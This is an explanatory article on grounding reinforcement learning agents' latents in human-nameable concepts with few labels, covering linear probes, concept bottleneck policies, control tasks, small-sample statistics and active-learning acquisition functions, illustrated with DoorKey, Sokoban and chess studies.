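# Grounding an agent's latent representations in human concepts with few labels

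## What it means to ground an agent's latents in concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation and often an image, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones.

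The policy is typically a neural network, which computes layers of intermediate numbers between the input image and the output action. An agent latent is a vector of these numbers, and it can be long. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban on a board of 64 squares. The agent's memory holds 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers, or 6,144 in all.

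People can't interpret such a vector by inspecting it, because training doesn't determine what each number represents. Reward depends on actions, and two networks may choose the same actions while encoding the situation differently. For example, a network may encode that a door is open as a faint pattern across hundreds of numbers, or not at all if the agent can get its reward without that information.

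Grounding means tying a latent, or some function of it, to a concept, so that its value tracks the concept's true value. A concept here is any property of a state that a person can name and judge, such as "the door is open". A person or another source has to supply the true values, called labels, for at least some states, and this is the part that takes the most effort.

### DoorKey, a small example

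For example, in DoorKey, a puzzle in the Minigrid collection of test environments, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation page, success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) and failure earns 0. The agent gets no reward for opening the door itself, so if its network learns to represent whether the door is open, that is only because the information helps it reach the goal.

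*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) describes each DoorKey state with 12 concepts. The agent's x and y positions have five possible values each, and its direction has four. The key's two coordinates have six values each, the door's two coordinates have five each, and "door open" has two. Four yes-or-no concepts record whether the agent can step right, down, left or up. These add up to 46 possible values, so a concept classifier for DoorKey has 46 outputs in 12 groups. The layout changes between episodes, so the classifier cannot rely on memorising one map.

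An annotator who labels one DoorKey state in full supplies 12 concept values. An annotation budget of 300 therefore yields 3,600 values if it counts states, as Ye and colleagues do, but 300 if it counts single values.

### Fitting a probe to a finished agent

One way to ground the latents leaves the agent as it is. An experimenter runs the trained agent, records the latent *h* at a number of states, obtains concept labels for those states, and fits a small classifier from latent to label. Such a classifier is a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the general linear form, which for a concept with several categories becomes

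$$\hat{c} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The labels determine only *W* and *b*, and the agent's own weights stay fixed. For "door open", *W* has two rows, one producing a score for "open" and one for "closed", and the higher score determines the prediction. This technique is standard for language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) critically reviews its use there.

Bush and colleagues probed the Sokoban agent for two concepts on every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe that reads the 32 numbers for one square has only 160 weights. The agent's later moves determine the correct labels, so the researchers could take them from 3,000 recorded episodes without an annotator. Probes trained on the raw board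 instead of the latents did far worse, which suggests that the agent, rather than the probes, had computed the concepts.

A probe needs labels only for a sample of states, which makes it useful when labels are scarce. But it can find only what the network happens to encode. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of this limitation on bird photographs, not on an agent. Linear probes on an ordinary species classifier got 9.3 per cent of the birds' attributes wrong, while networks trained from the start to predict those attributes got about 3 per cent wrong.

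### Building a concept bottleneck into the policy

Those better networks had a concept bottleneck. They compute f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to a vector of predicted concepts and f computes the final answer from these predictions and nothing else. For an agent the same construction gives the policy

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

in which g predicts concepts from the state s and f chooses the action. In Ye and colleagues' version, three convolutional layers (a standard design for images) turn the picture into a feature vector, and a linear layer turns this vector into concept predictions. A small network with two layers of 64 units then scores the actions. In DoorKey, f receives only the most probable value of each concept: twelve categories and no picture. If g mistakes an open door for a closed one, nothing downstream can correct the mistake except whatever the other eleven values happen to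 imply.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of this kind, which they call concept policy models (CPM), for teams of robots that play a game of tag. Training minimises a joint loss,

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

Here L_RL is the loss of the chosen reinforcement learning algorithm, and lowering it pushes the policy towards more reward. L_C is the concept loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which trains its agents with the same sum, computes L_C by adding one term per concept, using squared error for numerical concepts and log loss for yes-or-no ones. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the RL loss. Koh and colleagues note that, in the supervised case, λ near zero gives an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, while a very large λ amounts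 to learning g from the labels first and then fitting f.

This design assumes that the list of concepts contains everything the task requires. When Zabounidis and colleagues left out the opponents' relative position and orientation, the win rate in simulated two-against-two games fell from 0.83 to 0.23. Adding a side channel that carries additional information past the concept layer raised it to 0.51, though results varied widely between training runs. With such a channel, the policy is no longer f(g(s)), and an observer who reads the concepts sees only part of what determines the action.

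### Why the labels run into millions

L_C compares every prediction with a true value, so every state used in the loss must have a label. In image classification, people label a fixed dataset once, and training reuses it. An agent, however, produces new data as it trains. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ye and colleagues used throughout, collects a batch of states with the current policy, updates the network on that batch, and then collects a new one. Their DoorKey batches held 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 states, and training ran for four million steps. Labelling only the first few batches would not be enough. An untrained agent seldom gets the door open, so the early states contain few examples of an open door and hardly any of what lies behind it.

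Ye and colleagues adapted CPM to single agents so they could compare it with LICORICE, their own method for training with fewer labels. The adapted CPM used one labelled state for every training step. The last column below is the number of labelled states multiplied by the number of concepts.

| Environment | Concepts per state | States labelled for CPM | Single concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
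| PixelCartPole | 4 | 4 million | 16 million |
| DoorKey | 12 | 4 million | 48 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 1 million | 11 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 120 million |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 70 million |

With this many labels, CPM reached between 97 and 100 per cent of the reward earned by reference agents that received the true concepts directly, and its concept error was 0.01 or lower in all five environments. The labels came from programs, not people. These programs read the concept values from the environments' source code or the games' memory, much as a program supplied the true concepts to Zabounidis and colleagues. Labelling millions of states therefore takes little effort in a simulator, but there is usually no such program for a car in traffic. If one annotator spent ten seconds on each state, which is an arbitrary pace but not a slow one for twelve judgements,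 four million states would take more than 11,000 hours.

### Accurate, pure, and used

Suppose an agent has an output named "door open". Is its value correct? Does it carry information about anything besides the door's state? Do the agent's actions depend on it? A good answer to one question guarantees little about the others.

Concept error measures whether the value is right, using one minus accuracy for categories and mean squared error for continuous values. It can be low even when a classifier has learned nothing. If the door is closed in nine out of ten test states, a classifier that always outputs "closed" has an error of only 0.1. Most Sokoban squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues scored their probes with macro F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

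Purity is a separate matter, because training g to predict a concept ensures that the output contains the concept but does not restrict what else it contains. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, in the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. Suppose a "door open" output passes a raw score to f, and any positive score means "open". Training could settle on scores near 2 when the agent holds the key and near 4 when it does not, and f could use the difference. Such extra information is called leakage. In Almudévar and colleagues' terms, a pure representation Z of a concept C satisfies I(Z; X | C) = 0, meaning that Z gives no further information about the input X once the concept's true value is known.

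They made the argument for supervised models, and how far it applies to an agent depends on what f receives. In Ye and colleagues' DoorKey policy, f receives only the winning category, not the scores, so extra information could reach it only through wrong predictions. In PixelCartPole, the concepts are real numbers, such as the cart's velocity, which can still carry extra information. Measuring purity is a separate problem.

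A probe alone can't show whether the agent's actions depend on the concept. The DoorKey picture shows the door, so a latent computed from the picture can carry the door's state even if no later layer uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this effect in language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with their main verbs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and accuracy was hardly any higher for networks trained on ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. Without them, it fell to between 60 and 63 per cent in networks trained on ordinary data. An agent trained from scratch has no pretrained vectors, so the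 effect may well be smaller, but whether its actions depend on the concept still needs to be checked.

The check is to change the latent and see what happens. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version used on language models, in which the experimenter deletes the direction a probe has found and measures the loss of performance. Bush and colleagues added directions instead. On 200 Sokoban levels, they inserted the probe's vectors for "never" along the short route and for the appropriate direction at the start of a longer one. The agent then took the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, against about 30 per cent when they inserted random vectors of similar size. On another 200 levels, where the aim was to make it push a box the long way round, the rates were 56 to 81 per cent against 4 to 32. This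 is good evidence that the agent uses both concepts, though the levels were built for the test. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the edit had to be more precise to have any effect on standard difficult levels.

With a bottleneck, the experimenter can overwrite the concept values directly. Ye and colleagues show two DoorKey situations in which switching only the "door open" value changes the agent's next action. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved their policies from simulation to real robots, the model without a side channel won 25 per cent of its games, and 95 per cent once a program replaced its mistaken concepts with correct ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are based on 20 games, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

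The construction f(g(s)) guarantees that the output depends on the concept layer as a whole, but individual concepts may still have no effect. *Prism* (2026) tested this on an agent that plays Go through a bottleneck that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The test replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a given concept was active. For one concept, which covered 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. The win rate fell by 7 to 9 points for three others and by less than 5 points for the remaining 60.

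## Training a concept classifier from a handful of labelled states

Training a probe is usually the way to ground a latent that takes the least effort. Suppose an experimenter wants a probe for "door open" in DoorKey. The agent's last hidden layer has 512 numbers, and the experimenter can label 130 states with one concept value each. Building the probe takes five steps.

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes and save the states it visits.
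2. Record the latent *h* at each saved state, making sure that latent and state belong to the same time step.
3. Draw 130 of the states at random and ask the annotator whether the door is open in each.
4. Fit a linear classifier to 100 of the labelled states.
5. Count its mistakes on the other 30, which must play no part in the fitting.

The classifier computes w·h + b and predicts "open" when the result is positive. If y is +1 for an open door and −1 for a closed one, logistic regression, the usual fitting method, minimises

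$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when predictions are wrong or barely right. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

A concept activation vector is the same kind of classifier treated as a direction. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) defines it as a vector v for which σ(v·a) is at least 0.5 when a is the latent of an example with the concept, and below 0.5 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector points from the latents of closed-door states towards those of open-door states. A simpler method subtracts the mean latent of the closed-door states from the mean latent of the open-door states. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses directions of this sort in language models.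 This method has nothing to tune, which helps when labels are few, but it doesn't account for how the latent's numbers vary together.

### Why a perfect fit shows nothing

If three points in a plane do not all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however they are coloured. This is not true of four points. For example, if the red points are at two opposite corners of a square and the blue points are at the other two, no straight line separates them. In 512 dimensions, a hyperplane (the equivalent of the line) can separate any colouring of up to 513 points in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on.

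The classifier has 512 weights and the constant b. It fits the labels perfectly if w·h + b equals +1 or −1, as the label requires, at each of the 100 labelled states. That gives 100 linear equations in 513 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of labels when the points are in general position. The classifier could therefore fit all 100 labels even if the annotator had chosen them by coin toss, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the latent encodes the door's state. The exact solutions form a 413-dimensional family, and classifiers in it agree on the labelled states but can disagree nearly everywhere else.

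Labelling somewhat more states doesn't remove the problem. With 1,026 labelled states, twice the number of unknowns, a hyperplane can still separate the two classes in exactly half of all possible labellings.

### What thirty test states can show

Suppose the probe gets 27 of the 30 held-out states right. For an observed accuracy p̂ on n independent test states, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval of

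$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If a probe classifies 27 of 30 test states correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74 to 97 per cent. Its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one state in four or as low as one in thirty. With 300 test states and the same 90 per cent accuracy, the interval would narrow to between 86 and 93 per cent.

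The interval should also be compared with the accuracy of a constant guess. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes the features of a reinforcement learning policy, reports recovery, defined as (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the share of held-out states that the probe gets right and maj is the share that always guessing the most common value would get right. If the door is closed in 80 per cent of states, 27 correct out of 30 gives a recovery of 0.5. The ends of the interval give about −0.3 and 0.8, so the probe may be no better than always guessing "closed".

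Reporting only the best of several layers makes a score on a small test set even less reliable. A probe with a true accuracy of 80 per cent gets 27 or more out of 30 right about 12 per cent of the time. With 33 such probes, one per layer, the chance that at least one scores that high is 99 per cent if their errors are independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but the best score still tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, avoids this bias by choosing among probes on validation data and then scoring the chosen probe on separate test data, with at least 100 test examples per task.

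All of these calculations assume independent test states, but states from the same episode are not independent. Two consecutive DoorKey frames may differ by only one step of the agent. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can succeed on the test frame by having memorised the training frame. Assigning each episode entirely to the training set or the test set prevents this. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did so with OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Even then, 30 test states from five episodes contain less information than 30 states from 30 episodes, so the Wilson interval is too narrow for them. When labels are scarce, it is better to label a few states in each of many episodes.

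### Fewer free directions

Regularisation selects one of the many classifiers that fit the training labels. The squared penalty above favours small weights spread over many inputs. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, sets most of them to zero. Cross-validation can choose λ without using the test set. It fits the classifier on 80 of the 100 training states, checks it on the other 20, repeats this with a different 20 held out each time, and keeps the value of λ that does best. Each episode must again fall entirely on one side of the split. A setting from the literature may not suit so few labels. Bush and colleagues used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of only 0.001 for their Sokoban probes, but they trained on 106,600 transitions, or about 6.8 million labelled squares.

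Another safeguard is to shrink the latent before training the classifier. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which latents vary most. It needs no labels, so the experimenter can run it on every saved state on the training side. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the same robot policy, whose latent has 229,376 numbers (56 vectors of 4,096). The data are 788 snapshots from 50 runs. If the classifier uses only the ten leading components, a hyperplane can separate fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the possible labellings of 100 points, so a perfect fit would be unlikely to occur by chance. However, the agent may encode the door's state along a direction with little variance, which the analysis would discard.

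Another approach is to re-express the latent in features that already resemble concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite each latent as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. If one feature already corresponded to "door open", a handful of labels would be enough to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks in language models, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. They compared probes on such features with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks, all fitted to the original activations. Adding the autoencoder probes to this set of methods did not improve average performance at any number of examples. The result may not hold for agents, but it makes plain logistic regression a reasonable default.

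### Control tasks with random labels

Even when a probe has good held-out accuracy, the latent may not represent the concept, because the probe may have memorised a table that gives the right answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and applied it to ELMo, a language model. Their main task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever that word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the main task minus the accuracy on the control task.

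Their second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. This task involves pairs of words, so the simplest probe is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two words' vectors. The figures below are percentages for probes with default settings.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
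| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, adding the hidden layer raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and memorising by more than 21 points. Limiting the hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, did not help consistently. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, because the real rule takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary table does. A small labelled set therefore gives mild protection against memorising.

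For an agent, the random labels must be assigned to something that recurs in both training and test states. If each state were labelled by its own coin toss, any probe would score about 50 per cent on held-out states, and the control would be uninformative. In DoorKey, an experimenter could randomly assign "open" or "closed" to each of the 25 squares on which the agent can stand. A high held-out score on this control would mean that the probe can identify the agent's square and output the label assigned to it, which it may also be doing with the true labels.

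A classifier for "door open" could also learn to detect time instead, since the door tends to be open late in an episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for a similar problem in language models, where a probe might detect only how far along a chain of reasoning a state lies. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position and randomizes everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, where guessing gives 0.5. The same method would suit "door open" well, with time steps in place of positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps whole label sequences between trajectories. On one of its tasks, where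 guessing gives 0.5, ten of these permutations gave mean accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, compared with at least 0.9997 for the real probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because predicting fixed random labels, unlike modelling real language, is a rather trivial task for which the best possible model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the latent as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two classifiers on one latent than for comparing two latents. It is also noisy with 30 test states, because it is the difference between two uncertain accuracies. Repeating the control with many random draws needs no new annotations and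 shows how far the real probe's score lies above the whole spread of control scores.

### When a nonlinear classifier is worth its labels

A linear probe on 512 numbers has 513 parameters. A network with one hidden layer of ten units has 5,141, and one with 1,000 units has more than half a million. The extra capacity makes sense when the latent encodes the quantities that define a concept but not the concept itself. For example, a latent might linearly encode the x positions of the agent and the key, but not whether they are in the same column. A linear probe can compute the difference between the positions, but it can only set one threshold on it, so it cannot separate zero from the values on both sides, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. Fitting linear probes for the two positions and comparing their outputs in a program sometimes solves the problem with fewer labels.

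On Hewitt and Liang's dependency task, a probe with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than a bilinear probe under default settings. After tuning for selectivity, it fell slightly below the bilinear probe, at 90.5 per cent against 91.0, and only a probe with two hidden layers stayed ahead, at 92.8. The bilinear probe may therefore have been unable to extract some of the grammatical information. However, Hewitt and Liang trained on nearly 40,000 sentences, far more than a handful of labelled states. In *Refit the Probe*, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 0.961 to 0.969 in one sequence model and from 0.804 to 0.852 in another, but on a different set of models the probe with a hidden layer generally did worse than the linear one.

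*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer labels to compare two probes on a chess-playing network: logistic regression on a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network that received the vectors of all 79 input tokens. On standard chess positions, the neural probe was between 12 and 17 percentage points less accurate for each of six concepts. Its unusual design, which combines the tokens with one shared set of weights, may explain part of the gap. With a hundred or so labels, a linear probe should be the starting point. A nonlinear probe is worth using only if its accuracy on held-out episodes is higher by more than the uncertainty of the test, without an equal rise in accuracy on the control task.

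### How many labels recent studies used

There is little few-shot work on agents, and only a small part of it uses labels supplied by people. The closest example is from Lomasov and colleagues, who study a network with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. Players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. They labelled 40 positions for each of six concepts, such as "knight outpost" (a knight on a strong, protected square). For standard chess, the labels came from an existing suite of 1,500 expert-curated positions.

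Logistic regression probes scored between 71 and 82 per cent on standard positions and between 1 and 12 points lower on Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did even worse on Chess960 for all six concepts. For knight outposts, the Chess960 probe scored 59 per cent, against 68 for the probe trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse, but the small number of labels is at least as plausible an explanation. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe had about 32 positive examples in 1,024 dimensions, so a linear classifier could easily overfit.

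Lu and colleagues recorded five successful episodes for each of ten tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves a bowl. A program labelled every frame with up to 236 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Classifiers trained on OpenVLA's latents, which had 4,096 numbers each, exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in most of the 33 layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier can score well by always giving the same answer. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, but a fact that is false in 95 per cent of frames passes that filter, and always answering "no" is then 95 per cent accurate. They also point out that most objects stood in the same places in every task, which made the classification easy. Testing on separate episodes doesn't solve this problem, because the episodes are so alike.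 Reward also played no part in shaping these latents, since OpenVLA learned from demonstrations.

### Explaining a plan in the user's own vocabulary

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses concept classifiers to explain an agent's choice of plan. The agent presents a plan, and a user asks why it did not follow another one, called the foil. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the plan has the character jump over a skull, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. The user supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no concepts, and the classifiers, one per concept, convert any state into a list of the concepts present.

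The system uses these lists to build a small symbolic model of the task near the plan and the foil. The model contains action costs and preconditions, which are concepts that must hold for an action to be possible. To find why an action failed, the system treats every concept absent from the failing state as a candidate precondition. It then samples other states by random walks and tries the action in each. If the action succeeds in a state where a candidate is absent, the system rules that candidate out. The remaining candidates explain the failure. For example, moving left failed because "skull not on left" was false. If no candidates remain, the vocabulary lacks a needed concept. When the foil is possible but costs more than the plan, the system looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for each of the foil's actions, until the sum of these minimums exceeds the plan's cost.

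Each explanation carries a confidence score. Suppose an action succeeded in a state where concept c was present. If c is a precondition, it had to be there. If not, it was there with its ordinary frequency p(c). Starting from a prior probability q that c is a precondition, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{precondition}\mid c\ \text{present})=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,p(c)}$$

With q = 0.5, one such state raises the probability to 0.83 if the concept is present in 20% of all states, but only to 0.53 if it is present in 90%.

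The score also allows for classifier error. If classifiers were perfect, a report that c was absent when the action succeeded would rule c out. If the classifier is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the same report lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.012 for the rarer concept, just above the 0.01 at which the search discards a candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues needed this allowance because some of their less accurate classifiers missed concepts that were present, which made the simple search discard the true precondition and end with no candidates. Even a classifier that misses a concept in only 0.3 per cent of states has a 78 per cent chance of at least one miss in 500.

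Sreedharan and colleagues wrote ten concepts for each of two screens in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained each classifier on the contents of the game's memory, using about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, and held back 30 per cent for testing. Average accuracy was 99.72 per cent. They also built two variants of Sokoban, one with a switch that affects pushing and one with squares from which pushing is heavily penalised. Thirteen graduate students proposed concepts after playing, and the researchers kept 18 for the first variant and 32 for the second. The image classifiers for these variants had on average 216 and 178 positive examples per concept, respectively, used all other samples as negatives, and were over 99 per cent accurate. Scripts produced the labels in both games. The researchers note that the method would also work on a network's activations, but these experiments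 grounded concepts in game states, and the explanations concern the rules of the game, not the computations inside an agent.

The search found the correct explanation in every case. Its confidence was about 0.5 for three of the four Montezuma foils, which involved common concepts, 0.86 for the fourth, and above 0.99 for costs in Sokoban. In a user study, 19 of 20 students preferred the precondition explanation to a plain statement of which action had failed. The number who preferred the cost explanation is 16 of 20 in the main results but 14 in the appendix. The difference matters because, if students had no preference, 14 or more would choose it by chance nearly 6 per cent of the time. A further 48 students played the switch variant. Those who received concept explanations after a mistake finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw a heat map of the image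 regions important to an agent.

Sampling by script also makes it easy to overlook how much work a human annotator would have to do. The rarest concept in Montezuma's Revenge was present in 0.05 per cent of sampled states, so an annotator who labelled states at random would have to go through about 1.2 million to collect 600 positive examples.

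## Choosing which states and concepts to ask about

When an annotator labels states at random, much of the work goes to states that the classifier already gets right. In DoorKey, an agent may stay in front of a closed door for hundreds of frames, and the fiftieth "closed" label adds little to the first ten. Active learning uses the partly trained classifier to choose which label to request next. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes the aim of active learning as reaching a desired level of performance with as few queries as possible.

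### Active learning on a fixed pool

Suppose an experimenter can again collect at most 130 labels for "door open", each giving one concept value, and has saved a pool of 10,000 states from a trained DoorKey agent.

1. Set some episodes aside for testing, draw 30 states from them at random, and have the annotator label these.
2. Draw 40 states at random from the other episodes and have the annotator label them as a starting set.
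3. Train a concept classifier, or a committee of several, on all the training labels so far.
4. Compute the acquisition function, a score for how useful a label is likely to be, at every unlabelled state in the pool.
5. Ask the annotator about the ten states with the highest scores.
6. Add the ten answers to the training set and return to step 3, until the remaining 60 labels are gone.

The loop runs six times. Querying one state at a time would make better use of each answer, but the annotator would have to wait for retraining after every label. Retraining a linear probe takes seconds, whereas a large network may take longer to retrain than the annotator takes to label ten states. The pool can stay fixed here because the agent has finished training and its policy no longer changes.

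Random choice is the natural baseline for an acquisition function. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) implements it as an acquisition function that gives each candidate a random score between 0 and 1. An acquisition function that can't beat this baseline doesn't justify the retraining it requires.

### Four acquisition functions

The simplest score is the entropy of the classifier's prediction. If the classifier gives concept value c the probability p(c | s) in state s, then

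$$\alpha_{\text{ent}}(s)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid s)\log_2 p(c\mid s)$$

For a yes-or-no concept such as "open", the entropy of the classifier's prediction is 1 bit when it gives "open" a probability of 0.5, and 0 when it is certain. Ranking states by entropy for such a concept is the same as ranking them by how close the probability is to 0.5.

A single classifier trained on 40 labels can be confidently wrong, so its own probabilities are a poor guide to what it has yet to learn. A committee gives a second signal. Ye and colleagues train N concept models on the same labels and, for concepts with categories, use the variation ratio, which is the share of members that do not vote for the most popular value:

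$$\alpha_{\text{VR}}(s)=1-\max_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[\tilde g_i(s)=c]$$

Here g̃ᵢ(s) is the value that member i predicts, and the bracket equals 1 if that value is c and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose five members predict which way the DoorKey agent is facing, and they vote right, right, right, up, down. The most popular value has three of the five votes, so the variation ratio is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The table compares this with other possible votes and gives the entropy of the vote shares.

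| Votes on the agent's direction | Variation ratio | Entropy of the votes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, right, right | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, right, up, up | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| right, right, right, up, down | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| right, right, up, down, left | 0.6 | 1.92 |

The variation ratio doesn't depend on how the minority divides its votes, so the two middle rows tie. Ties are common with small committees. Five members voting on a yes-or-no concept can produce only the ratios 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so hundreds of states in a pool of 10,000 may share the top score. The tie-breaking rule then largely determines which states are chosen.

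For continuous concepts, such as the cart's velocity in PixelCartPole, Ye and colleagues use the variance of the members' predictions:

$$\alpha_{\text{var}}(s)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde g_i(s)-\mu(s)\right)^2$$

where μ(s) is their mean. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.055. The variance depends on the unit of measurement, so an experimenter who wants to compare a velocity with an angle has to rescale both first.

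A committee is useful only if its members can differ. Neural networks usually differ when training starts from different random weights. The regularised logistic regression probes described earlier would not, because their loss has a single minimum that every member would reach. They need different training data, such as random samples of the labelled states. A single network with dropout can substitute for a committee and takes less compute. Dropout switches off random units, so repeated predictions for one state vary. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) combines dropout with real ensembles because dropout alone tends to produce predictions with too little variety.

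Expected information gain, which this literature often calls BALD, separates two reasons for being unsure. If member i gives the probabilities pᵢ, and H is the entropy, then

$$\alpha_{\text{EIG}}(s)=H\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}p_i(\cdot\mid s)\right]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}H\left[p_i(\cdot\mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the committee's averaged prediction, and the second is the average of its members' individual uncertainties. Suppose every member gives "open" a probability of 0.5 in a camera frame that doesn't show the door. The averaged prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0. In another frame, half the members put the probability at 0.99 and the other half at 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits. A label for the second frame will show which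 half of the committee is wrong, while a label for the first would be close to random given what the frame shows.

Entropy scores the two frames equally. The variation ratio also separates them poorly, because members with predictions near 0.5 will fall on either side of it by chance and so appear to disagree. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) makes the same distinction, and classes only the information gain as a measure of the model's own uncertainty. The difference matters less when concepts are easy to see. In a DoorKey picture that shows the whole grid, hardly any state is ambiguous, so most disagreement comes from a lack of labels.

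### Whole states or single concept values

These formulas score one concept, but Ye and colleagues query whole states. To rank DoorKey states, an experimenter has to combine twelve concept scores into one, and the ranking depends on how they are combined. Suppose the committee has a variation ratio of 0.4 on "door open" in one state and agrees on everything else, while in a second state it has a ratio of 0.2 on three concepts and agrees on the rest. An experimenter who ranks states by their average score would query the second state, which averages 0.05 compared with 0.033 for the first, but one who ranks them by their maximum score would query the first.

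*Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) scores each concept for uncertainty, diversity, and how well the chosen examples cover the pool. It gives more weight to concepts that are central in a graph of how the concepts depend on each other, then selects whole texts for a language model to annotate.

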